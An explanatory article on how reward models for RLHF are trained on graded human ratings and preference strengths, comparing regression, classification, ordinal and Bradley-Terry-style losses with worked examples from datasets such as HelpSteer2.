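# Loss functions for reward models trained on graded labels

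## What is a graded label, and how does a reward model learn from one?

Developers train a reward model to give responses to prompts numerical scores that reflect human judgments. They use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for turning a language model that merely continues text into an assistant that answers well. People judge a sample of responses, the reward model learns to imitate their judgments, and its scores replace human judgments for the rest of training. The judgments are often graded labels, which record a degree. An annotator may rate one response from 0 to 4, or compare two responses and mark one as "slightly better" or "much better". To train on these labels, a developer must choose a loss function, the formula that measures how far the model's output is from the label. The choice matters because different losses use different parts of the information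 in a grade.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard design. The developer takes an ordinary language model and adds a small linear layer that turns the model's internal state at the last token of the response into one number, $r(x,y)$, for prompt $x$ and response $y$. In each step of training, the model scores some responses, the loss compares the scores with the labels, and an optimizer shifts the model's parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. If two sets of scores have the same loss, training on the labels does not favor either one.

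### What the score is for

The best-known use is to train a policy, the model whose responses the developer wants to improve. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Because the score is only a stand-in for human judgment, developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far:

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

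Here KL divergence measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from its starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Lambert derives the policy that maximizes this quantity:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. So the size of a reward gap, the score of one response minus the score of another to the same prompt, has direct consequences. Take two responses that start out equally likely and differ by one point of reward. With $\beta = 1$ the better one ends up about 2.7 times as likely as the other; with $\beta = 0.1$, about 22,000 times.

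Best-of-n needs no further training of the policy. The developer draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, so only the order of the scores within a prompt matters. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) used n = 64.

Filtering is more demanding because a developer who wants good examples for further training may score a large pool and keep everything above a cut-off, which requires scores that are comparable across prompts. A toy example in Lambert's book has five prompts with four responses each. Keeping the best response per prompt takes one from each, while keeping the best five overall takes two from the third prompt and none from the fifth.

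### Ratings, comparisons and the distance between grades

An absolute rating is a grade for one response, and a pointwise loss uses one response and its rating. A graded comparison records which of two responses is better and by how much, and a pairwise loss uses the difference between the reward model's scores for the two. The two kinds of label are easy to confuse because either can be stored as a single integer. In its early RLHF work, for example, Anthropic collected comparisons on an eight-point scale with no middle option. Lambert notes that it then kept only which response was preferred before training the reward model.

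Comparisons spare annotators from having to keep a private standard steady from one task to the next, as they must when they rate each response alone. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, conclude that comparisons are generally easier to give and suffer less from bias and inconsistency. However, each comparison carries little information. Asking how strongly the annotator prefers one response can recover some of what is lost.

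The integers in a graded label can form an ordinal or an interval scale. On an ordinal scale, only their order has meaning, so 4 is better than 3 and 3 is better than 2. On an interval scale, the steps are also equal, so going from 0 to 1 is as large an improvement as going from 3 to 4. Averages and differences are meaningful only if the steps are equal.

Suppose three annotators each rate two responses, A and B, to the same prompt. The first gives A a 4 and B a 3, the second gives them 3 and 2, and the third gives them 2 and 0. A averages 3 and B about 1.67, a difference of 1.33. If the top grade counts as 10 instead of 4, the order of the grades stays the same, but A's average rises to 5 while B's doesn't change, so the difference grows to 3.33. Every annotator still rates A higher, but the size of the difference depends on the spacing between grades, which the annotators weren't asked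 about.

There is little reason to expect equal steps on real scales. In HelpSteer2, a dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, a helpfulness grade of 4 means perfectly helpful, 3 mostly helpful and 0 not helpful. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, call these grades ordinal and therefore measure agreement between annotators with a quadratic weighted Cohen's kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. But the quadratic version treats the grades as an interval scale, with equal steps. It weights each disagreement by the squared difference between the two grades, so a 0 against a 4 counts sixteen times as much as a 0 against a 1.

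The strength ratings in comparisons have the same problem. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) released the companion dataset, whose annotators were told to choose "slightly better" (1) only when the two responses were equally correct and followed instructions equally well. "Much better" (3) covered cases where one answer was correct and the other was not. Moving from 1 to 3 can therefore mean moving from a difference in taste to a difference in correctness.

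### The plain Bradley-Terry loss

The usual way to learn from comparisons ignores strength altogether. It rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each item a hidden positive strength $p$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ at

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

Writing each strength as $p = e^{r}$ allows the score $r$ to be any number. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$ then gives

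$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A reward gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%.

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Taking the logarithm and changing its sign turns this into a loss for each pair, with $y_c$ the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one:

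$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss is about 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.31 when the chosen response leads by one point, and 1.31 when it trails by one. It keeps falling as the lead grows, but ever more slowly. If annotators split two to one, the total loss over the three votes is lowest when the gap is log 2, or about 0.69, where the predicted probability is two thirds. If they are unanimous, a larger gap always has a lower loss, so no gap minimizes it. In practice, the scores stay bounded because one set of parameters has to fit every pair and because developers commonly train for a single pass over the data.

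Now add to every score an amount $f(x)$ that depends only on the prompt. The gap becomes

$$\big(r(x,y_c) + f(x)\big) - \big(r(x,y_r) + f(x)\big) = r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r),$$

and $f(x)$ has vanished. A model that adds 50 points to every answer about cooking and subtracts 50 from every answer about tax law has exactly the same loss as one that does neither. Wang and colleagues draw the practical conclusion in *HelpSteer2*: under this loss, a response that scores 4 on one prompt need not be better than a response that scores 2 on another. They add that the arbitrary offset makes it harder to train a policy.

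The objection is right for filtering with a single cut-off, but it doesn't apply to best-of-n, where the offset shifts all n candidates equally. In policy training, the offset's effect depends on the algorithm. In the formula for the optimal policy above, $Z(x)$ absorbs the offset completely, and a training algorithm that compares each response with others to the same prompt also cancels it. An algorithm that standardizes rewards over the whole dataset leaves the offset in as extra noise.

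### Both kinds of label on the same responses

A fair test of different losses requires both ratings and comparisons of the same responses, and such data are rare. Lambert's 2026 survey of the field still lists NVIDIA's HelpSteer series as the largest recent release of human preference data, so much of the evidence on this question comes from the two datasets from 2024.

HelpSteer2 has 10,681 prompts, nearly all from conversations that ChatGPT users shared, with two responses to each, mostly from NVIDIA's own models. About 1,000 annotators in the United States rated the responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each annotator rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other, so that a much better response would get a much higher grade. These "absolute" ratings therefore partly reflect a comparison between the two responses.

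At least three people rated each response. If their helpfulness grades differed by more than two points, two more people rated it, and Wang and colleagues kept the three annotations that agreed best. They then dropped prompts where those three still differed by more than two points, about 10% of the samples. Together, these steps and the vendor's own quality checks removed roughly half of all annotations. Agreement on helpfulness began at 0.465, rose to 0.706 with clearer guidelines and quality control, and ended at 0.791.

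For HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators then compared the two responses. They chose from six grades, from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. A seventh option was for pairs in which neither response was valid. The vendor sent each task to three to five people. Wang and colleagues took the three closest labels, averaged them and rounded to the nearest integer. They removed the 10% of tasks where those three labels spanned more than two points, then a further 22% of the samples, where the rounded average was 0. That left 7,118 pairs. Agreement was 0.489 in the raw comparisons, 0.843 after they removed the tasks with widely spread labels, and 0.878 after they removed the samples that averaged 0.

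The 0.878 figure overstates how much people agree about responses, because picking the three closest labels out of five raises agreement whatever the annotators think. Under the HelpSteer2 rules, a response could pass even if its five annotators gave it 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, every possible grade, because any three neighbouring grades span only two points. The raw figure of 0.489 is a better guide to what a new annotator would do.

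Responses A and B show how one annotator's disagreement can be lost. B's grades of 3, 2 and 0 span three points, so two more annotators would rate it. If they gave it a 2 and a 1, the closest three grades would no longer include the 0. Suppose the three original annotators also compared the responses, and their preference strengths matched their ratings, putting A ahead by 1, 1 and 2. These labels span only one point, so the comparison passes at once. Their average of 1.33 rounds to "slightly better", which omits the third annotator's stronger preference.

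The 22% include pairs with a two-to-one vote. Labels of −1, −1 and +1 average to −0.33, which rounds to 0, so the pair is dropped from the dataset. Wang and colleagues regard such pairs as noise, which is reasonable if the aim is to learn clear differences. But these are also the pairs that would teach a model when to keep its reward gap small, and they are missing from both the training and validation sets.

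### Do ratings and comparisons carry the same information?

Differences in helpfulness ratings largely, but not entirely, match direct comparisons between responses. Across HelpSteer2-Preference, with the near-zero pairs put back in, the correlation between the two is 0.90. Two responses can both deserve a 3 even when most readers would prefer the same one. Ratings tie in about 27% of pairs, and in 45.5% of those ties the annotators still consistently prefer one response.

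Some of that 45.5% must be chance, because annotators could not declare a tie. If three people choose at random between the two "slightly better" options, all three will agree a quarter of the time. Among five people, at least three will always agree, which is all the three-closest rule requires. The figure is better read as an upper limit on what the comparisons add to tied ratings.

Bansal and colleagues collected the two kinds of label independently and allowed ties. Over 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small early model, human ratings on a 1-to-7 scale agreed with human comparisons only about 41% of the time. In most of the mismatches, one method produced a tie and the other a preference; the two methods favored opposite responses in about 14% of all pairs. People also disagree with each other. When Bansal and colleagues checked a fourth annotator's comparisons against the majority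 of three others, giving half credit where only one side called a tie, agreement was 62.7%. Scoring ratings against comparisons by the same rule gives about 63%, so ordinary disagreement between people could account for much of the mismatch. It does not obviously explain why ratings produced more ties than comparisons did (40.8% against 30.9%). Comparisons seem to separate responses that a coarse scale lumps together, though only ratings record whether either response was any good.

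### One set of grades, several losses

The table shows what each family of losses would derive from the six grades for A (4, 3, 2) and B (3, 2, 0), before any cleaning.

| Loss | Training target | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | A: 3; B: 1.67 | The spread of opinion: three grades of 3 would give A the same target |
| Classification | A: one third each on grades 4, 3 and 2; B: one third each on 3, 2 and 0 | The order of the grades |
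| Ordinal | Share of grades at or above 1, 2, 3 and 4. A: 3/3, 3/3, 2/3, 1/3; B: 2/3, 2/3, 1/3, 0/3 | Any fixed distance between grades |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | A preferred, three votes to none | The strength of preference and the level of both responses |
| Pairwise with strength | A ahead by 1, 1 and 2 | The level of both responses |

A regression loss, usually squared error, treats the grade as a number to predict. Under squared error, the best single prediction for A is the average of its three grades, which assumes equal steps between grades. A classification loss treats the five grades as separate classes and learns a probability for each. This preserves the disagreement among the grades but ignores their order. An ordinal loss uses the order and learns thresholds, the points on a hidden reward scale where one grade changes to the next. In the example, A has a larger share of grades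 above each of the four cut-offs than B does, so A ranks higher however the grades are spaced.

The pairwise losses depend only on the difference between two grades. If the third annotator had given A and B a 4 and a 2 instead of a 2 and a 0, the last two rows would be the same, even though the annotator would have judged B passable rather than useless. Ignoring the absolute grades can also be an advantage if the third annotator is a harsh grader who marks everything two points lower than other people would.

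## How do regression and classification losses learn from ratings?

Regression and classification are the two standard ways to train a reward model on absolute ratings. With enough data, both methods can give the same score to any given response, but the model learns different things in order to produce it. The difference shows when annotators disagree or when a response is unlike anything in the training data.

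### Squared error and the average grade

A regression loss compares the score with the grade $g$ as two numbers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \big(r(x,y) - g\big)^2$$

If $m$ annotators grade the same response, their average loss splits into two parts, where $\bar g$ is the mean grade:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i}(r-g_i)^2 = (r-\bar g)^2 + \frac{1}{m}\sum_i (g_i-\bar g)^2$$

Only the first part depends on the score, and it is zero when the score equals the mean grade. The best scores for responses A (graded 4, 3 and 2) and B (graded 3, 2 and 0) are therefore 3 and about 1.67. The second part measures disagreement among the grades (0.67 for A and 1.56 for B). The score can't change it, so the reward doesn't reflect that disagreement.

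Squared error also relies on equal steps between grades: a score of 3 for a response graded 4 gives a loss of 1, and so does a score of 1 for a response graded 0. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) derives squared error from the further assumption that labels scatter around the prediction in a bell curve of fixed width. Grades near the end of a scale can't follow that curve. If the prediction is 4 on a scale from 0 to 4, some raters may give a 3, but none can give a 5.

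A reward model's last layer is called its head, and a regression head usually computes $r = w\cdot h + b$ from the internal state $h$. A dataset such as HelpSteer2, with five graded attributes, allows either one output for helpfulness or five outputs, each with its own squared error. Wang and colleagues trained both versions from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and measured pair accuracy on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. The helpfulness-only head scored 93.0 and the five-attribute head 92.4. The five-attribute head was ahead only in the category that pairs a good response with a great one (85.5 against 84.2). These gaps are small. A single output is simpler to use, because policy training needs one number, and with five outputs the developer must decide how much each attribute should count.

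### A probability for every grade

A classification head has one output $\ell_k$ for each grade $k$. The softmax function turns these outputs into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss compares them with target probabilities $q_k$:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{\ell_k}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} = -\sum_k q_k \log p_k$$

With a single grade per response, the target is one-hot: probability 1 on that grade and 0 on the rest. With several annotators, the target can be the share of votes for each grade. Either way, the loss is lowest when $p$ equals $q$. To get a reward out of the probabilities, the developer usually takes the expected grade:

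$$r(x,y) = \sum_k k\,p_k$$

A perfectly trained model reproduces the vote shares for A and B, so its expected grades are 3 and 1.67, the same scores that regression gives.

This method still assumes equal steps between grades, but only in the formula for the reward, which multiplies each probability by $k$. Training with vote shares uses no distances between grades, so a developer who doubts that the steps are equal can replace the values of $k$ with other numbers without retraining.

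A cruder way to read the head is to take the most probable grade. *IntelliAsk* (2026), which trains a reward model to judge research questions, has one classification head per attribute and adds up the most probable grades. This discards a lot of information that would help with ranking. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers with three classes (bad, normal and good) and tested them on four reward-model benchmarks. Choosing the most probable class allows only three possible scores, so many pairs must tie, and it gave an average benchmark score of 54.3. Assigning the classes values of 2, 5 and 8 and taking the expected value gave 70.6.

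The expected grade also stays between 0 and 4, because it is an average of the grades with nonnegative weights that sum to one. A linear head has no such limit. Suppose that moving the internal state some distance along $w$ raises the score from 2 to 3. Moving it three times as far raises the score to 5, a grade no annotator could give. Squared error penalizes such a score during training, but it doesn't limit the scores the model gives to new kinds of responses. In a classification head, the same movement can only shift probability among the existing grades, so the score can approach 4 but never pass it. This limit affects how a policy can exploit the reward, but it doesn't make the underlying ranking more accurate.

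### Putting distance back into cross-entropy

One-hot cross-entropy depends only on the probability assigned to the correct grade. Suppose the label is 4 and two models each give it a probability of 0.60. The first puts 0.37 on grade 3, the second puts 0.37 on grade 0, and both put 0.01 on each remaining grade. They receive the same loss, even though the first puts nearly all its probability on adjacent grades and the second splits it between the two ends of the scale.

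| Loss for a response graded 4 | 0.37 on grade 3 | 0.37 on grade 0 |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot cross-entropy | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Cross-entropy with a smoothed target | 0.78 | 1.89 |
| Squared error of the expected grade | 0.21 | 2.37 |

A classification loss ignores the order of the ratings. With very many labels this would do little harm, because the vote shares would show that people who hesitate to give a 4 tend to give a 3. With few labels, the model has no information that a 3 is weak evidence for a 4.

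Two-hot targets partly fix the problem for labels that fall between grades. A label $g$ between grades $k$ and $k+1$ puts probability $g-k$ on the upper grade and the rest on the lower one. In an example from *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026), a label of 3.7 becomes 0.3 on grade 3 and 0.7 on grade 4. The mean of this target is still 3.7, whereas rounding to a one-hot target would change it to 4. But for a whole-number grade, a two-hot target is the same as a one-hot target, so the two models in the table would still tie.

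HL-Gauss, a histogram loss with a Gaussian target, spreads every label over its neighbours. It centres a bell curve of width $\sigma$ on the label and gives each grade, or bin, the share of the curve that falls inside it:

$$q_k \propto \Phi\!\left(\frac{z_k + \Delta/2 - g}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{z_k - \Delta/2 - g}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $z_k$ is the centre of the bin, $\Delta$ is its width, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With one bin per grade and $\sigma = 0.75$, a label of 4 becomes a target with probability of about 0.66 on grade 4, 0.31 on grade 3 and 0.03 on grade 2. This is the smoothed target in the table, which clearly favors the near miss.

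Smoothing also biases the target on short scales. In the same example, the target's average is 3.63, not 4, because there are no bins above the top grade to hold the upper half of the bell. A model that fits the target perfectly will underrate the best responses and, by symmetry, overrate the worst. Using narrower bins with a narrower bell reduces the error. Adding bins beyond the ends of the scale also reduces it, but lets the score fall slightly outside the scale. Farebrother and colleagues recommend a $\sigma$ of 0.75 bin widths, which spreads a label over about six bins. That is sensible with 51 or 101 bins, but a 0-to-4 scale with one bin per grade has only five. Smoothing also brings the assumption of equal steps between grades back into training, because the bell curve measures distance in grade units.

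A third option keeps the softmax head but applies squared error to the expected grade, with or without cross-entropy. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (Wu, White and colleagues, 2025) adds a regression loss to a classification loss and learns the weight of each during training. In six simulated control tasks, the combination mostly matched or beat either loss alone. But the 2,000 ratings in each experiment were synthetic, made by applying cut-offs to the simulator's own reward, so they contain none of the disagreement found among real annotators.

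### When opinion splits

Suppose half the annotators rate one response 0 on a 0-to-4 scale and the other half rate it 4, while everyone rates another response 2. Regression predicts 2 for both. Classification learns a distribution for each, with probability split evenly between 0 and 4 for the first response and all of it on 2 for the second.

Yet the expected grade is 2 for both responses, so a developer who uses only that number gains nothing from the richer model. To tell the two apart, the reward has to include a measure of spread. Chen and colleagues suggest subtracting a multiple of the model's uncertainty from the expected grade. If the measure is the standard deviation and the multiplier is 0.5, the divisive response's reward drops to 1 and the unanimous one's stays at 2. They offer this as an idea for future work, and the developer would still have to judge whether a divisive response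 deserves a lower reward.

*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) finds that disagreement in repeated ratings of HelpSteer2 responses often forms clusters or opposite camps, whereas squared error assumes a single bell curve. But the usual data cleaning can erase such a split before training. If five annotators give a response 0, 0, 4, 4 and 4, HelpSteer2's rule of keeping the three closest grades turns it into a unanimous 4. Averaging the grades before smoothing them also loses the split, because a 0 and a 4 become a single bell curve around 2.

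Models can learn some of this spread from vote shares. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026), the predicted variance had a rank correlation of roughly 0.3 to 0.45 with the variance of the human ratings on three datasets. Models trained on the full distribution often did better than models trained to predict the variance directly, but they rarely predicted a variance of zero, even where the annotators nearly agreed. A wide predicted distribution can mean that people disagree about a response or that the model has too little evidence about it, and you can't tell which from the probabilities alone.

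### Judges that print a grade

Many developers use a language model as a judge that reads a response, often writes some reasoning, and then outputs a grade. Standard fine-tuning of such a judge is classification, even without an added classification head, because the model already assigns a probability to every possible next token and training applies cross-entropy to the token for the correct grade. This loss ignores how far a wrong grade is from the correct one. Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025) note in *TRACT* that when the true grade is 1, probability on the token "5" is penalized as much as probability on "2".

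Ordinary decoding outputs the most likely grade. Another method takes the probabilities of all the grade tokens, rescales them to sum to one, and computes the expected grade. Suppose a judge gives one response a 45% probability of a 4, 35% of a 3 and 20% of a 2, and another response a 90% probability of a 4 and 10% of a 3. Ordinary decoding gives both a 4, but their expected grades are 3.25 and 3.9.

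This adds almost no computation, and the gains are modest. *REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied it to Prometheus 2, an open judge model with 7 billion parameters, on four benchmarks. The average Pearson correlation with the reference grades rose from 59.1 to 60.7 (out of 100), and the Spearman rank correlation rose from 57.6 to 59.8. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on the order of pairs, fell from 49.3 to 47.8, probably because reference grades often tie while weighted scores almost never do.

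Changing the loss seems to matter more than changing how the score is read. Chiang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to grade without written reasoning. The average Pearson correlation was 0.488 with cross-entropy and a printed grade, and 0.623 with squared error on the expected grade. The two setups also differ in how the score is read, but the Prometheus result suggests that this accounts for only a small part of the gap.

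This result has two limitations. The training grades came from GPT-4, not from people. Zhang and colleagues also prove that predicting the mean grade, which minimizes squared error, maximizes Pearson correlation, the benchmark's measure. The benchmark therefore favors losses that train a model to predict the mean.

Their own method trains the judge's reasoning by reinforcement learning, and it shows why it helps to use the grade probabilities in the reward. Suppose two chains of reasoning both end in a correctly printed 5, one with a probability of 0.9 on that grade and the other with 0.8. A reward based on the printed grade is the same for both, even if it is a squared error. On the Mistral model, training on the printed grade gave a Pearson correlation of 63.4 with a squared-error reward and 64.1 with a right-or-wrong reward. Training on the squared error of the expected grade gave 66.0,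 and adding a cross-entropy term for the correct grade raised it to 67.9, so the two losses seem to complement each other here.

### Learning grades from preferences

The Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model of Chen and colleagues uses the same grade tokens but doesn't need ratings. Its prompt contains an instruction to give a score from 1 to 9, where 1–3 is bad, 4–6 is normal and 7–9 is good. Because the scale stops at 9, every grade is a single token. The model takes one response at a time, and its probabilities for the nine digit tokens are rescaled to sum to one, which gives a distribution over grades.

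The training data are plain preferences. For each pair, the model imagines drawing a grade for the chosen response and, independently, a grade for the rejected one. It sets the probability of the preference to the chance that the first is higher:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r) = \sum_{s} p_c(s) \sum_{t<s} p_r(t)$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, and the reward is again the expected grade. If the two distributions are the vote shares of A and B, A is higher in six of the nine equally likely combinations of grades, the grades tie in two, and B is higher in one, so the predicted chance of preferring A is two thirds. But all three annotators graded A higher. The prediction is too low because the formula treats the two grades as independent, whereas a harsh annotator is harsh to both responses.

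Training on preferences alone also doesn't determine the absolute level of the grades. The loss is zero whenever the chosen response's whole distribution lies above the rejected one's, whether the grades are 9 and 1 or 3 and 2. Moving a little of the chosen response's probability from grade $s$ to $s+1$ lowers the loss only if the rejected response has some probability at $s$, so the comparison stops affecting the grades once the two distributions no longer overlap. Whether a response gets a 7 or a 4 must then depend on its other comparisons, or on what the language model already associates with the digits in the prompt.

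Region Flooding Tuning labels the absolute quality of each response as bad, normal or good, and training rewards probability only in the matching third of the scale. In the simplest version, when a good response is paired with a bad one, training rewards any combination of a grade from 7 to 9 for the good response and a grade from 1 to 3 for the bad one. All these combinations rank the pair correctly, so a 7 counts as much as a 9 and training no longer pushes the two responses apart. "Flooding" restores that push by extending the square block of combinations into a triangle. Removing flooding lowered scores by 1.0 to 2.9 points on a benchmark of questions with checkable answers. The boundaries between the three regions are set by hand, whereas an ordinal loss would learn its thresholds from the data, but moving the boundaries barely changed the results (73.8 against 73.9).

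Chen and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on about 130,000 preference pairs. It scored 1.1 to 2.1 points higher on each of four benchmarks than the same model trained with a Bradley-Terry loss. Adding the quality labels then raised the score on checkable questions from 66.1 to 67.3 but lowered the RewardBench score from 91.3 to 88.9. They attribute the drop to the labels, which came mostly from GPT-4o and which they could check only for tasks such as mathematics and coding. In a separate role-play experiment with labels from human experts, the method improved every measure. This fits their explanation, although the experiment also differed from the benchmarks in other ways.

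### What carries over from critics

Much of the enthusiasm for classification comes from another part of reinforcement learning, the training of critics. A critic predicts the return, which is the total reward a policy will collect from its current position onward, and training compares that prediction with what happened. For years, squared error was the usual loss for critics.

In 2024 Farebrother and colleagues replaced squared error with HL-Gauss and improved results in Atari games, chess, robot manipulation and Wordle. A softmax head with squared error brought no gain on Atari, and two-hot targets did worse than plain squared error when the agent learned from its own play, so the improvement needed both cross-entropy and smoothing. They attribute part of the improvement to HL-Gauss coping better with noisy, moving targets. The targets move because the algorithm computes them partly from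 the network's own predictions.

*Start Classifying* (2026) compares regression and classification losses in critics for language models that learn to solve mathematics problems. The average score over five test sets was 15.9 with squared error, 14.9 with one-hot targets, 17.6 with two-hot targets and 18.7 with HL-Gauss. On one of the test sets, HL-Gauss also lowered the Brier score, the average squared error of a predicted probability, by 19.4%. According to the paper, squared error is a valid way to estimate an average, and the gain comes from easier optimization and better calibration. Its experiments cover only Qwen models with 4 to 7 billion parameters. Outside critics of this kind, *Seer* (2026) uses an HL-Gauss head with 201 bins to guide the search of small research agents.

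The method applies directly to reward models, which are also language models with a small head that outputs one number. The warning about one-hot targets applies too. They did worse than squared error even though they used the same kind of multi-output head as HL-Gauss.

The size of cross-entropy's gain over squared error may not carry over to reward models, because human grades are fixed and so the targets don't change during training. On fixed labels of correct or incorrect answers, *MASPRM* (2025) found that cross-entropy beat squared error by at most 0.8 points and sometimes not at all.

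Returns also differ from grades in having real units, so a bell curve around 0.7 spreads probability over values that are close to 0.7. If a policy succeeds half the time, 0.5 is the correct prediction, and whether a given attempt succeeds is only chance. The steps between human grades have no such units, and when half the annotators give a 0 and half give a 4, the average may be a grade that none of them would agree with.

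## How can a pairwise loss use the strength of a preference?

Plain Bradley-Terry training treats "slightly better" and "much better" as the same label. How much this matters depends partly on how the score is used. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, since stretching or squeezing the scores doesn't change which response comes out on top. That holds for best-of-n, but in policy training with a KL penalty the size of the reward gap matters too. Preference strength can also improve the ranking itself. If annotators find A much better than C but only slightly better than B, B is probably better than C, even if nobody has compared the two.

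Plain comparisons contain some information about preference strength, because annotators disagree more often when two responses are close in value. Sun and colleagues describe the Bradley-Terry model in these terms: every response has a fixed true value, each annotator misjudges both values a little, and the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution. But a typical dataset has only one choice per pair, so the reward model must estimate from similar pairs how a larger group would have split. A strength label provides this information more directly, if annotators use it consistently.

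### Margins, weights and soft labels

Developers have added strength to the Bradley-Terry loss in three main ways. With $\Delta$ for the reward gap $r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)$, the losses are:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} &= -\log\sigma(\Delta - m)\\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}} &= -w\,\log\sigma(\Delta)\\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} &= -p\,\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\,\log\sigma(-\Delta)
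\end{aligned}$$

Meta introduced the margin $m$ in *Llama 2* (2023), the report on its open chat models. Meta's annotators chose among four strengths of preference, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". For these four strengths, Meta tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and smaller margins of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Wang and colleagues introduced the scaled loss for HelpSteer2-Preference, with weights $w$ of 3, 2 and 1 for "much better", "better" and "slightly better".

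Apple designed the soft-label loss for the models in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, its 2024 technical report. The developer sets $p$, the probability that an annotator would prefer the chosen response, according to the strength of the preference. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example values 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for four strengths.

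Each loss's pull on the gap is minus its derivative with respect to $\Delta$, so training widens the gap when the pull is positive and narrows it when the pull is negative. The table shows the pull for a "much better" pair.

| Loss | Pull | At gap −3 | At gap 1 | At gap 5 | Best gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | $1-\sigma(\Delta)$ | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.007 | No finite value |
| Margin, $m=3$ | $1-\sigma(\Delta-m)$ | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 | No finite value |
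| Scaled, $w=3$ | $w\,(1-\sigma(\Delta))$ | 2.86 | 0.81 | 0.02 | No finite value |
| Soft label, $p=0.95$ | $p-\sigma(\Delta)$ | 0.90 | 0.22 | −0.04 | 2.94 |

At a gap of 1, the margin and the weight have nearly the same effect. When the model ranks the pair badly wrong, the plain pull is already close to its maximum of 1, so a margin can add almost nothing, while the weight still triples it. At a gap of 5, the margin makes the pull about 18 times as strong as the plain one, so much of the pull it adds falls on pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

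Wang and colleagues defend the scaled loss by comparing loss values. At a gap of 1, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94, and they worry that the high margin loss could push the model away from a correct prediction. But training updates depend on the slope of the loss, not its value. The two slopes are almost equal at this gap, and both losses push the model to widen it in the right direction. Their comparison at a gap of −3 supports the scaled loss better, because the scaled loss is nearly three times as steep there, as well as higher (9.15 against 6.00).

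In Meta's test, the larger margins raised accuracy on "significantly better" pairs from 79.1% to 80.7%. Accuracy on "negligibly better" pairs fell from 54.5% to 54.3%, and the average rose from 62.5% to 62.9%. The margins also pushed the scores toward two extremes. This is natural because the loss rewards wider gaps, and a model can meet any margin on the pairs it ranks correctly by multiplying all its scores by a large enough number. Meta noted that PPO, a common algorithm for policy training, can be sensitive to this change in the scores. The benefit may also shrink as policies improve, because the share of "negligibly better" pairs rose sharply over 14 batches of Meta's data, and a margin of 0 gives these pairs the plain loss.

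Soft labels behave differently at large gaps. Because $\log\sigma(-\Delta) = \log\sigma(\Delta) - \Delta$, the soft-label loss equals

$$-\log\sigma(\Delta) + (1-p)\,\Delta,$$

which is the plain loss plus a fixed charge for every point of gap. With $p = 0.95$ the charge is 0.05 per point. The plain pull fades as the gap grows, so the charge eventually outweighs it and training pushes the gap back down. The two balance at $\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 2.94 for the strongest grade and 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62 for the others. Each grade thus has a target gap, as it would under squared error on rating differences, but the soft label's pull can never exceed 1 in either direction, however far the gap is from its target.

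Apple reports that soft labels worked better than Llama 2's margins. A developer can also use both. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), soft labels alone didn't help the model tell similar responses apart in ambiguous pairs, but a margin that varied by pair helped slightly.

### What the weights do when annotators disagree

A pair with weight 3 contributes the same gradient as three copies of that pair with weight 1, so scaling the loss amounts to sampling strong preferences more often. The ratios between the weights matter more than their absolute size, because Wang and colleagues trained with AdamW, an optimizer that normalizes the size of its steps. Tripling every weight would therefore change very little.

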